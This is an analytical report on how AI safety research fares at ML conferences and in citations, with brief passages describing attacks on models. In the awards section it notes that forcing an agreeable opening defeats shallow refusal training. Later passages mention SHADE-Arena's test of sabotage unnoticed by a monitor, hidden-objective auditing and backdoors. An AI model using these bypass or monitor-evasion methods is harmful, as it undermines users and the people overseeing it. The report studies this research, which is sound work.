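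The third step should use the versions authors originally submitted, because they may rewrite their abstracts after acceptance. People should also check a sample of the labels on rejected papers, since a classifier that misses more safety papers among the rejected submissions than among the accepted ones would make safety's acceptance rate look too high. With about 1,500 safety submissions in a year, chance would move the rate by roughly two percentage points in either direction, so the method could detect an advantage of three points but not half a point.

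The same calculation would fail at NeurIPS, where rejected papers are public only if their authors choose to release them. Xu and colleagues tried it for 2024 and found 4,562 accepted papers but only 268 rejected ones, which would imply an acceptance rate of 94%. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) describes a similar gap in the public records of position papers, which omit rejected papers that their authors withdrew.

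### Why some subjects do better

A higher acceptance rate for safety papers could mean that reviewers like the subject, that the papers are better, or that area chairs treat the scores differently. Xu and colleagues tried to separate some of these explanations using 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, which they sorted into topics by title and abstract. Among the 146 topics with enough papers, acceptance ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from photographs.

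They then compared papers with the same average review score. Among papers that scored about 5 out of 10, ICLR accepted 53% in the five most successful topics and 7% in the five least successful. Much of this gap may come from combining six years of scores. Accepted papers averaged 6.4 in 2025 but 5.4 in 2026, so a 5 was a much better score in 2026. Topics with most of their papers in that year would look favored even if area chairs treated every topic alike.

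In 2026, the median gap between two topics at this score was about six percentage points. Luck could also account for much of that. If two topics each had 75 papers at this score, and every paper had a 50% chance of acceptance, the median gap would be between five and six points. The more convincing evidence comes from a statistical test that considers all 146 topics together and allows the meaning of a score to change each year. In that test, topic helped predict the decision beyond the score (p = 0.028). The effect is probably real, but it may well be small for a typical topic.

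Xu and colleagues checked some simple explanations and found little support for them. Reviewers in the stricter topics were no more confident, and acceptance did not fall more in areas that grew faster. But a topic effect is not necessarily unfair, because an area chair may have good reasons to depart from the scores, such as a persuasive written review.

Safety research may benefit from being new. Xu and colleagues picked ten emerging topics, including language-model agents and methods for reducing false statements by models. In 2025, ICLR accepted 40.5% of the papers on these topics, compared with 32.2% overall. A year later the figures were 32.5% and 28.5%, so the advantage had halved. Part of the advantage may come from how they chose the topics, which had to be growing quickly. Researchers tend to move into a topic after seeing others succeed in it, so a high acceptance rate in 2025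 could have caused the growth. If safety papers also benefit from being new, their advantage may shrink as the subject becomes more crowded.

The advantage also depends on who judges the papers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, compare pairs of ICLR 2024 submissions and choose the better one. They combined millions of choices into a ranking and accepted as many papers from the top as the conference had. Under this ranking, 51% of papers in the societal considerations area would have been accepted, compared with 30% under human review. In learning theory, the rate would have been 12% instead of 50%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may favor practical applications or struggle with difficult mathematics. The model is also old, and a current one might produce different results. But the experiment shows that replacing human reviewers with an AI system can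 change which subjects succeed, even when the total number of accepted papers stays the same.

### A separate track and a workshop

The AAAI conference has a special track for alignment, with its own chairs and criteria. In its call for papers for the 2026 conference, AAAI (2025) told reviewers to consider a paper's relevance to alignment, its engagement with earlier alignment research, the novelty of its method or analysis, and the quality of its evaluation. The subjects range from modelling human preferences to governance and the control of superintelligent systems. Authors have to choose between this track and the main one, and the conference does not move papers between them.

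dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), an index of the proceedings, lists 106 papers in the alignment track. They include a formal analysis of barriers to alignment and a philosophical paper on conceptions of intelligence, so the track does have room for conceptual work. They also include a benchmark for writing Chinese essays and a metric for the realism of three-dimensional shapes, which few definitions of alignment would cover.

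The track probably grew between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 proceedings run to 586 pages (AAAI, 2025). If those papers were as long on average as those from 2026, there were about 63 of them. AAAI has not published submission numbers with either set of papers, so there is no way to tell whether the track became easier to enter or received more submissions.

Workshops are smaller events held alongside a conference, usually with a lower bar for acceptance. One covers mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs internally. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, report that submissions rose from 143 at ICML 2024 to 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026. As program chairs in 2026, they rejected 59 papers before review. The venue had room for about 200 posters,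 a quarter of the submissions, and they accepted further papers as virtual posters. The workshop's acceptance rate was therefore above 25%, but we can't infer from that how interpretability papers fare at the main conference.

Their analysis also shows how a subject's acceptance rate can fall without reviewers becoming stricter. They ran the papers through Pangram, a tool that estimates how much of a text an AI system wrote. Papers that Pangram rated as heavily AI-generated had a much lower acceptance rate than those it rated as human-written. If a popular subject attracts many heavily AI-generated papers, its acceptance rate will drop even if careful work has the same chance as before.

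The tool also flagged many reviews as AI-generated. For 24 heavily AI-generated papers, the chairs compared a review that looked AI-generated with one that looked human-written, and the AI-looking reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. The sample is small and the tool can make mistakes, but review scores from 2026 may partly reflect language models' ratings of AI-generated papers.

### Safety papers that won awards

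At least three papers that won awards at the main ML conferences in 2025 and 2026 are about safety or alignment by their own description. "Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" won an outstanding paper award at ICLR 2025. Its experiments show that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes the first few words of its answer, so an attacker who can force the model to begin with something agreeable can often get the rest. The paper also tests ways to make the refusal hold beyond those first words.

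The other two are the ICML position papers described earlier, one on safety and the future of work and the other on alignment techniques as tools for censorship. Both are conceptual and won prizes reserved for position papers, so they did not compete with experimental work.

"Artificial Hivemind", which won a best paper award at NeurIPS in 2025, is a borderline case of AI safety research. It uses 26,000 open-ended questions and 31,000 human judgments to measure how similar language models' answers are. It concerns a possible harm from widely used AI systems, but a definition of AI safety centered on misuse and loss of control would probably exclude it.

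ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists two outstanding papers and an honorable mention, none of them about safety in the narrow sense. The closest, "LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation," found that models performed 39% worse on average when users spread a request over several messages. ETO's broad definition of safety might include this problem, but Silva and Oduro would treat it as reliability. "Transformers are Inherently Succinct" consists of mathematical proofs about what a common type of neural network can express, so theoretical work without a benchmark can win a top award. The honorable mention went to a faster method for a matrix calculation used in training.

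Awards are too rare to show whether committees favor safety papers. If a committee chose three papers at random from a conference where 8.3% of papers were about safety, it would choose no safety papers 77% of the time. If each pick were twice as likely to be a safety paper, the committee would still choose none 58% of the time.

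## Comparing citations

Conferences decide on a paper within months, but the paper can collect citations for years. Safety research appears to do well by citations. ETO found that the average safety article from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, while the average AI article had 16. In ETO's earlier release, which covered 2017 to 2022, the averages were 33 and 16.

These figures are evidence against the claim that researchers overlook safety work in general, since a neglected subject would not normally average 75% more citations than its field. But the average could be 28 even if most safety papers had fewer than five citations, and it doesn't show whether the citations go to the work that does most for safety.

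### Why the averages mislead

A few papers usually receive most of a field's citations, which pulls the mean far above the count for a typical paper. The invented figures below, for ten safety papers and ten other AI papers, reproduce ETO's averages of 28 and 16.

| Group | Citations of each paper | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 9, 19, 230 | 28 | 4 |
| Other AI papers | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 20, 30, 65 | 16 | 8 |

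The safety papers have the higher mean, but their median is half that of the other papers. One paper has 230 of the safety group's 280 citations, and without it the group's mean would be 5.6. If we pair each safety paper with each non-safety paper, the safety paper has more citations in 30 of the 100 pairs, fewer in 66 and the same number in four.

Real citation counts can be just as lopsided. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) studied 692 papers on bias in AI, a subject ETO counts as safety. The papers had a mean of 93.5 citations and a median of 9.

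ETO's newer data, for 2019 to 2024, suggest that citations are also skewed across safety research as a whole. The 11,829 safety articles with an American author averaged 48.1 citations, but the 1,643 of them that were among the most-cited tenth of the world's safety articles for their year averaged 235.3. About 14% of the American articles therefore received 68% of the citations, and the rest averaged about 18. The median American article must have fewer than 48 citations, and probably has far fewer. The average for AI research in general is presumably inflated in the same way, so the typical safety article may still have more citations than the typical AI article, but we would need the medians for both groups to know.

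Age also distorts the averages because older papers have had longer to collect citations, though totals don't rise steadily with age. *Beyond Content* (2025) found that papers from 2017 had the highest totals at NeurIPS and ICML, while papers from 2015 had the highest at ICLR. It therefore ranked each paper against others from the same year, which is fairer than comparing raw totals.

Safety's average may have fallen from 33 to 28 between ETO's two releases because its articles were newer in the second. That release dropped 2017 and added 2023, a year with an especially large number of safety articles, which had had little time to attract citations. If safety research grew faster than AI research overall, its articles are also younger on average, and comparing articles from the same year would show a larger advantage for safety than 28 to 16.

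A different problem is that ETO's broad definition includes some work useful to people with no particular interest in safety, such as a bank that has to explain its credit decisions. The prominent clusters of safety research in ETO's earlier release included algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and out-of-distribution detection (recognizing inputs unlike the training data). A popular explanation method could raise the safety average even if nobody cited a paper on alignment. Silva and Oduro's narrower definition would remove most of these papers, and the average for the remaining papers could be higher or lower than 28.

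### Papers from companies and universities

Citations also depend on who wrote a paper. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five AI companies with six American universities. It uses keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers about safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025. Its definition of safety and reliability covers alignment, testing, interpretability, bias, privacy and policy.

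Many of these papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit by author. If a paper has 100 citations and four authors, two of whom work at OpenAI, then OpenAI gets credit for half a paper and 50 citations. This prevents a company with one author on a large collaboration from getting full credit for it. It doesn't correct for the extra attention that a famous company's name may bring.

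The table shows their results for generative AI papers of all kinds, with credit divided in this way.

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

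The companies produced 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. The pattern was similar for papers on safety and reliability. The universities produced 438 of these and the companies 255, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. Most of the companies' lead came from papers on alignment and on testing models.

Strauss and colleagues' data are missing the citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. The paper had about 13,000 citations, more than all of MIT's generative AI papers combined. Every author worked at OpenAI, so the company would get full credit. Including these citations would raise OpenAI's total by 73% and its average from 278 to about 480.

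The typical industry-funded paper also received more citations, so a few famous papers don't explain the whole gap. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers 49,811 papers published from 2018 to 2022 at ten AI conferences, including ICML and ICLR but not NeurIPS. Papers that acknowledged industry funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none.

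Still, funding is a weak predictor of how often any one paper will be cited. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations. They take this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but squaring the correlation, as is usual, gives less than 2%.

Neither study shows how many citations the same paper would receive under a different institution's name. Companies have more computing power, and they make the models that other researchers use and therefore cite. They also choose what to publish, and if a company releases its most striking results and keeps the rest private, its average citation count will be higher than that of a university that publishes nearly everything.

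### Papers that introduce benchmarks

Some researchers suspect that publishing a benchmark is the surest way to be noticed, since everyone who later tests a model on it has a reason to cite it. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, tested this for three problems with language models: jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety training; prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads; and hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as facts. They compared 31 papers that introduced a benchmark with 382 that did not, all from the two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

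On average, the benchmark papers scored lower than the others on all five measures of influence. They had 30.6 citations each, compared with 47.8 for the others, and fewer citations per day since release. Their code had about 55 fewer stars on GitHub, where most researchers share code and users can star projects they like. It also gained fewer stars per day, and the papers citing the benchmark papers came from fewer scientific fields.

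The results varied by subject. Benchmark papers on jailbreaks had more citations per day than other jailbreak papers and did better on both measures of stars. Benchmark papers on prompt injection also had more citations per day and reached more fields, though papers in both groups had about 20 citations each. Hallucination benchmarks scored less than 60% of the other hallucination papers' average on most measures. The overall averages partly reflect a difference in subject, because 13 of the 31 benchmark papers were on hallucination, compared with only about a quarter of the comparison papers.

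The averages also reflect a few very popular papers. Chu and colleagues therefore ran a rank test, which works like the comparison of 100 pairs above. They paired every benchmark paper with every non-benchmark paper and measured how much more often one side led. The benchmark paper led more often on stars, by 35 percentage points, even though benchmark papers had fewer stars on average. It also led more often on citations, by 13 points, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.237).

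The study by Chu and colleagues included only 31 benchmark papers, so it can rule out a very large citation advantage for them but not a modest one. The margin of error runs from a lead of 32 points for benchmark papers to a deficit of 7 points. Because that range includes a worthwhile advantage, it doesn't support their conclusion that any real difference is small.

Introducing a benchmark did not reliably bring more citations than publishing something else on the same problem, which complicates the belief that benchmarks are rewarded. But Chu and colleagues counted a paper as a benchmark only if it created one. A paper that proposed a new defense and reported its score on somebody else's benchmark went into the other group, so the comparison was not between benchmarks and conceptual work. Researchers may therefore gain a great deal by choosing problems that already have benchmarks, even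 if they gain little by building new ones.

Working code and a prominent author may both attract citations. Benchmark papers whose code Chu and colleagues could get to run had more citations per day than those with no accessible code, though the technical quality of the code made no clear difference. Citations also rose with the prominence of the best-known author, with a correlation of 0.73 between citations and that author's h-index (the largest number h for which the author has h papers with at least h citations each). Prominent authors did not write better code by the study's measures. They may have had better ideas, or readers may have noticed their papers more, but the study could not separate these explanations.

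### Use, mention and criticism

A citation count adds together citations that serve very different purposes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, sorted the citations in 1,746 papers from language-processing conferences into three kinds. About 60% were mentions, which only give background. Another 21% were supporting citations, which draw on the earlier work's evidence, methods or findings, and 19% were contrasting citations, which dispute the earlier work or treat it as a rival to beat. These percentages are approximate because a language model assigned the labels, and its agreement with the majority view of three human readers was moderate (a kappa of 0.60).

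Highly cited papers appeared more often as background. Works that authors only mentioned averaged 670 citations, while those they contrasted with their own averaged 322. Once a paper becomes the standard reference for a subject, people may keep citing it without using its results.

Even when a paper mentions a tool, its author may not have used it. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, examined more than 500,000 papers that cited foundation models, which are large general-purpose models adapted to many tasks. They separated papers that used or customized a model from papers that only discussed one. Over five years, counting citations overstated adoption by 160%, so a citation count would suggest 260 papers had adopted a model for every 100 that actually had.

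Language models may make citations even less informative. Liu and colleagues removed the citing sentences from papers and had six models write replacements and choose works to cite. The share of contrasting citations fell from 19% to between 11% and 17%, and the models chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors had chosen. The models were given little more than the surrounding sentences, and for some models about half or more of the references matched no record in the database. A newer model with a search tool would probably do better. But if researchers let models choose their references this way, highly cited papers will gain still more citations and face less criticism.

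### Adopting a method for its usefulness

Researchers or companies that use an alignment method may not be using it for safety. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard version, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer, and a reward model trained on these preferences supplies the reward.

Researchers widely regard RLHF as alignment work. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) selects four papers, each with over 1,000 citations, as highly influential in defining technical alignment. Three of them are about learning from human feedback or preferences. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as the foundational technique of current alignment and reports that all the leading labs use it. RLHF would be one of the field's greatest achievements if adoption and citations measured success at making AI safe.

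But RLHF also makes a better product. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that consistently rewarding harmless answers makes harmful ones less likely, and that training a model to be helpful makes it much easier to use. Without that training, a model that has only learned to predict text is erratic and poor at following instructions. A company that cared only about sales would have good reason to use RLHF. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the method as central to the success of InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

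RLHF's value for safety is more disputed. The same paper argues that RLHF makes harmful answers less likely but leaves the model able to produce them, so an unfamiliar kind of attack may bring them back. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that further training, or deleting selected parts of the network, can remove the safety behavior fairly easily. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) goes further and treats RLHF as a way of adapting a model to a particular use, not as a method that can guarantee safety. RLHF still helps, since a chatbot that refuses most harmful requests is safer than one that refuses none, but the protection is much weaker than its universal adoption might suggest.

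*Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes OpenAI as saying it used RLHF to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned," and Google as saying it did so to "further improve" its chatbot, Bard. Both descriptions fit a method that serves safety and sales at once, so they don't establish why the companies adopted it.

Safety researchers disagree about how much RLHF mattered commercially. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post by a researcher who had worked on the method, argued that RLHF was not very important to companies' profits at the time because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. A commenter replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and attributed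 most of that effect to RLHF. Another commenter doubted that safety researchers had changed the outcome, because the team that built ChatGPT would probably have used RLHF or something equally good without them.

These are informed guesses about what would have happened otherwise. If the first commenter is right, some of RLHF's success made the safety problem more urgent by speeding up the development of powerful systems. Citation counts can't test these guesses, because the InstructGPT paper would have the same 13,000 citations whether or not the commenter is right.

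Reading the sentences that cite RLHF papers would show how much researchers value the method for safety better than counting citations does. A reviewer could record, for a random sample of citing papers, whether each one used RLHF to make a model more helpful, used it to reduce harm, tested whether the safety behavior lasted, or only mentioned it. A paper that broke an RLHF model's safety training would then count as evidence about the method's limits, whereas counting citations would add it to the method's apparent success.

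## Finding which safety problems and methods get published

Alignment training, the subdomain that includes RLHF, is one of the most heavily published parts of safety research. It makes up nearly a fifth of the safety papers in both the three-conference count and Silva and Oduro's ten-conference count. Both counts give each safety paper one main subdomain, and they use the same list of subdomains, except that the ten-conference list has two extra categories.

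The three-conference count covers 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to mid-2026, and the ten-conference count covers 2,182 from 2020 to 2025. The totals are close enough to compare the numbers directly.

| Subdomain | What it studies | Three conferences | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 457 | 398 |
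| Adversarial robustness | Withstanding inputs designed to cause errors | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | Filters and other defenses around a model | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on work people can't easily check | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could do serious harm | 55 | 11 |
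| Monitoring | Watching a model for bad behavior as it works | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems interacting | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | The mathematics and philosophy of goal-directed agents | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 | 21 |
| Control | Getting safe work from a model that may resist oversight | 9 | 2 |
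| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop and how to prepare | 8 | 6 |
| Model organisms | Models given a flaw on purpose, for study | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | AI's role in biological threats | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems' interests matter morally | 2 | 1 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Testing for harmful, biased or unreliable output | no category | 91 |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | Outside checks on AI systems | no category | 13 |

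### Many papers on a few problems

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers in the ten-conference count and 60% in the three-conference count. Most of that gap comes from how the counts divide papers between red-teaming and adversarial robustness, since a paper that attacks a chatbot and then measures how well it resists the attack could go in either category. Together, those two categories make up 25% of the papers in each count. With adversarial robustness included, the four categories make up 73% of the papers in one count and 78% in the other.

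The counts agree much less about the small categories. The three-conference count has 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, and the ten-conference count has 11. Part of the reason may be that the ten-conference count has two extra categories, which could have taken in papers that test a chatbot for harmful answers. The counts also cover different years, and the three-conference count includes 999 papers from 2026, when newer subjects had had more time to grow. For agent foundations, the ten-conference count is larger, with 37 papers against 27, perhaps because it covers seven more conferences.

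Silva and Oduro count 28 papers, or 1.3% of the total, on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk. They conclude that the catastrophic risks the field cites publicly to justify its work are almost absent from its published research. In the three-conference count, the same four categories contain 101 papers, or 4.3%, which is still a small share. But their conclusion holds only if no other category addresses catastrophic risk. Scalable oversight deals with AI systems that people can't supervise directly, and some interpretability researchers look for hidden goals in models. Other interpretability papers have little to do with catastrophe, since any general insight into how models reason qualifies under the ten-conference rules. Subdomain labels therefore don't identify a paper's purpose well enough to show how much of the field works on catastrophic risk.

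The mix of topics has also changed. By Silva and Oduro's count, interpretability and monitoring together fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending, training and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations went from six papers out of 34 to about eight out of 1,282. Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared", but only its share fell, from 17.6% to 0.6%, because the total number of safety papers grew.

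The results are least certain for the early years. Adversarial robustness is the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022 in the three-conference count, but more than half of the 2020 papers in the ten-conference count are on interpretability and monitoring. Under the ten-conference count's rules, attacks on narrow vision models are reliability research rather than safety research, which would exclude many older robustness papers.

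### What a single label hides

In March 2025 Anthropic published "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives". *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, describes the work as a game in which one side hid a goal in a model and the other had to uncover it. The paper would fit under model organisms, auditing, scheming or interpretability, so a count that gives each paper only one label undercounts the other three.

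Counting only one subdomain per paper can greatly understate the size of a small category. If a tenth of the 657 interpretability papers also studied deception, counting them would raise the total for scheming and deception from 34 papers to about 100. Silva and Oduro let their model add a second subdomain to each paper, but their published totals use only the first. Counting both would show the size of the undercount.

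Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of who is working on what, lists some papers under more than one topic. For example, "Prover-Estimator Debate" appears under debate, in which AI systems argue so that a person can judge them, and under the use of existing models to align new ones. This makes it easier to find everything on a topic, but adding up the lists would count some papers twice.

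Mistakes in labelling also matter more for small categories. Mislabelling just 1% of the papers in the three largest subdomains as dangerous-capability evaluations would add 16 papers to a category that has 11. Silva and Oduro found that DeepSeek and Gemma agreed on the broad group of subdomains for 85% of the safety and ethics papers in their comparison, with a high kappa of 0.83, but did not report agreement for individual subdomains. The counts therefore support the broad pattern that a few subdomains hold most of the papers, but they can't show whether the field published more on agent foundations than on scheming.

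### How safety papers support their claims

Silva and Oduro also recorded each paper's methods and evidence. A paper could have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
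| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

All but about 135 of the 2,182 safety papers use an automated metric, which is any score a program can compute, such as the percentage of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses. So at most about 6% of the papers rest on argument or proof alone. Much conceptual work appears outside these conferences' main tracks.

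About 24 safety papers report a human study, and about nine report an audit. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the model was given only titles and abstracts and would miss a small user study described later in a paper. The codebook also has a separate category for human evaluation, which the published table omits. If that category covers people rating a model's answers, as its name suggests, more safety papers involve people than the 1.1% implies.

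The gap between safety and ethics papers partly reflects where they appeared. Conferences on language processing and machine learning published 97% of the safety papers but only 66% of the ethics papers. The other ethics papers, about 1,445, appeared at three ethics conferences, where interviews and audits are probably more common. About 1,331 ethics papers had no automated metric, so all of them could have come from those three conferences, though that is unlikely. Comparing safety and ethics papers from the same conference would show how much of the gap is due to the subject.

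### The dispute over excluded harms

Silva and Oduro argue that the lack of evidence from people helps explain whose suffering the field overlooks. Researchers have documented harm to Black people by studying systems in use. They found, for example, that a health-care program referred too few Black patients for extra care, and that face-analysis software made more errors on darker-skinned women. A model's benchmark score in a laboratory would not show how a hospital uses its predictions. Of the 77 papers that name Black or African-diaspora communities, 21% used data from participants, 19% studied deployed systems and 14% reported audits, all many times the rates in safety research. Even among these papers, such evidence is not the norm, since at most 54% used any of the three kinds.

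Silva and Oduro's wider argument draws on the cultural theorist Sylvia Wynter, who held that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he stood for all humanity. They argue that the usual definition of AI safety reflects a similar choice, because it classes some harms as catastrophes and others as bias. AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control, but most set none for discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks cover it. Silva and Oduro say these frameworks influence which tests people build, and that the tests influence which research gets funded and published.

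They found that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The figure ranges from 2% for interpretability to 46% for auditing, with red-teaming at 22%. They told the model not to count catastrophic risk by itself, or "harmful content" in general, so a paper about preventing an engineered pandemic that could kill millions might not count as mentioning harm to people. The 11% therefore measures how often safety papers discuss harm to particular people or groups, and is weak evidence of whether the researchers care about people in general.

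A more basic objection is that the safety class was bound to contain little about race, because the rules assign most research on social bias to the ethics class. Silva and Oduro accept this but reply that they meant to test the prevailing definition. They base their argument on how often safety papers mention race, what vocabulary papers on race use and where those papers appear.

The number of safety papers that mention race still depends on those rules, so the papers' vocabulary is better evidence. Of 254 papers focused on race, 245 describe the harm in the language of ethics, three use the language of safety, alone or with that of ethics, and six use neither. Among papers that both models labeled as focused on race, Gemma agreed with 96% of these vocabulary labels. But both models had each paper's class when they labeled its vocabulary, which may have influenced the labels.

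The finding about where papers were published depends least on how the papers were classified. The three ethics conferences published 55% of the papers focused on race, though they account for only 2.5% of all the papers in the collection. The four machine learning conferences published 30, or 12%. This is good evidence that machine learning conferences publish little research on race. Such research is scarce among their ethics papers as well as their safety papers, so the definition of safety cannot be the whole cause.

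The argument is most persuasive when a safety measure itself causes harm. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that hate-speech filters, methods for making models less toxic, and alignment training can harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. All of these papers present the problem as one of ethics. A filter meant to protect users fails at its job when it mistreats some of them, even if, as a defender of the narrow definition could say, fairness is a separate goal with its own experts and conferences. Safety researchers who test the filter only on a standard benchmark may never discover this failure.

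Such a filter is the kind of problem that AI safety and AI ethics researchers could both work on. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) mapped 3,550 papers from the two fields. They describe several ways the fields deal with their disagreements, including open confrontation and ignoring each other, and argue that working on shared problems is one of the most promising.

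### Why a topic might be rare

A topic can be rare at conferences because few people work on it, because they don't submit their papers, or because reviewers reject them. The number of accepted papers is a product of all three:

accepted papers = papers written × share submitted × acceptance rate

A list of ten accepted papers doesn't show how many papers researchers wrote or submitted. They could have written 40 and submitted 35, written 300 and submitted 35, or written 300 and submitted 250. In the last case, the acceptance rate would be only 4%.

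Estimates of how many people work on each subject provide a partial test. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organizations that do technical safety research, with a main category and an estimate of full-time staff for each. The estimates total about 600 people. The table compares each category's share of the staff with its share of accepted safety papers.

| Category | Staff | Papers, three conferences | Papers, ten conferences |
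|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 20% | 28% | 35% |
| Evaluations | 17% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Control | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Agent foundations | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

In the evaluations row, the three-conference count includes only dangerous-capability evaluations, while the ten-conference count also includes the two extra categories. The staff numbers are their author's rough guesses, based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. Each organization gets only one category, so all 40 of Anthropic's listed researchers are counted under interpretability. The list also leaves out most university researchers who work on these subjects only part-time.

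The small number of people working on agent foundations could be enough to explain why the subject has so few accepted papers. The three active organizations in that category have about eight staff in total, and their share of the workforce is close to the subject's share of accepted papers. The field's oldest group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. The similar shares don't show that reviewers treat agent foundations fairly, because conferences could have rejected many papers by those eight people and accepted papers by researchers elsewhere.

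Evaluations have far fewer accepted papers than interpretability, even though neither staff nor money is scarce. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research alone have about 100 staff working on evaluations. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts $96.7 million in grants for evaluations, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, compared with about $1 million for interpretability, excluding companies' own spending.

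Evaluators often publish outside the main conference tracks. When the UK AI Security Institute found in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated 32-step network attack, it published the result in its own report. Arb Research notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, the documents released with new models. A company that must decide whether to release a model next week has little reason to wait months for reviewers. Some evaluation papers also go to datasets and benchmarks tracks, which the ten-conference count leaves out. This suggests that evaluators often don't submit to the main tracks, although those who do may also be rejected at a high rate.

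The figures for control are harder to interpret. Arb Research estimates that between 5 and 50 people work on it full time and lists 22 papers and posts from 2025. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists about 200 under interpretability, or roughly nine for every one on control. Among accepted papers in the three-conference count, there are 73 on interpretability for every one on control. Conferences therefore seem to publish even less on control than its share of the work would suggest. Part of the difference arises because many academics study interpretability without appearing in a survey of safety research, and part comes from how papers are labeled. For example, "SHADE-Arena", one of the 22 items, tests whether AI agents can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing, so a classifier could easily label it as monitoring.

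Of the possible explanations, rejection has the least direct evidence. BestHub's *Why Do Papers with a '?' in the Title Achieve a 45%* gives ICLR's acceptance rates by keyword. In 2026 the rate was 16.3% for "security" and 13.5% for "backdoor", a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, while the conference as a whole accepted about 27%. This is a secondhand summary, and the keywords also include papers outside safety research. If the figures are right, though, the number of accepted papers on a topic is an unreliable guide to how often such papers are rejected. Attacks and defenses make up a quarter of the accepted safety papers in both counts, yet part of that work is apparently rejected unusually often.

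A direct test would be to calculate ICLR's acceptance rate for each subdomain, counting a paper under its secondary subdomains as well as its main one. The dataset *ICLR 2026* already contains submissions with their abstracts and reviews. If the nine accepted control papers had faced an acceptance rate of about 27%, they would have come from about 33 submissions. A total of 150 submissions would suggest that reviewers rejected most of the work, while 15 would suggest that they accepted most of it.

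One year of ICLR would not provide enough data on the rarest topics. If a topic had 30 submissions, each with an ordinary chance of acceptance, luck alone could produce from about 4 to 13 accepted papers. Combining several years would reduce the effect of luck on the acceptance rate. The analysis would also need to compare papers of similar quality, perhaps by having subject experts grade a sample without knowing which papers were accepted.

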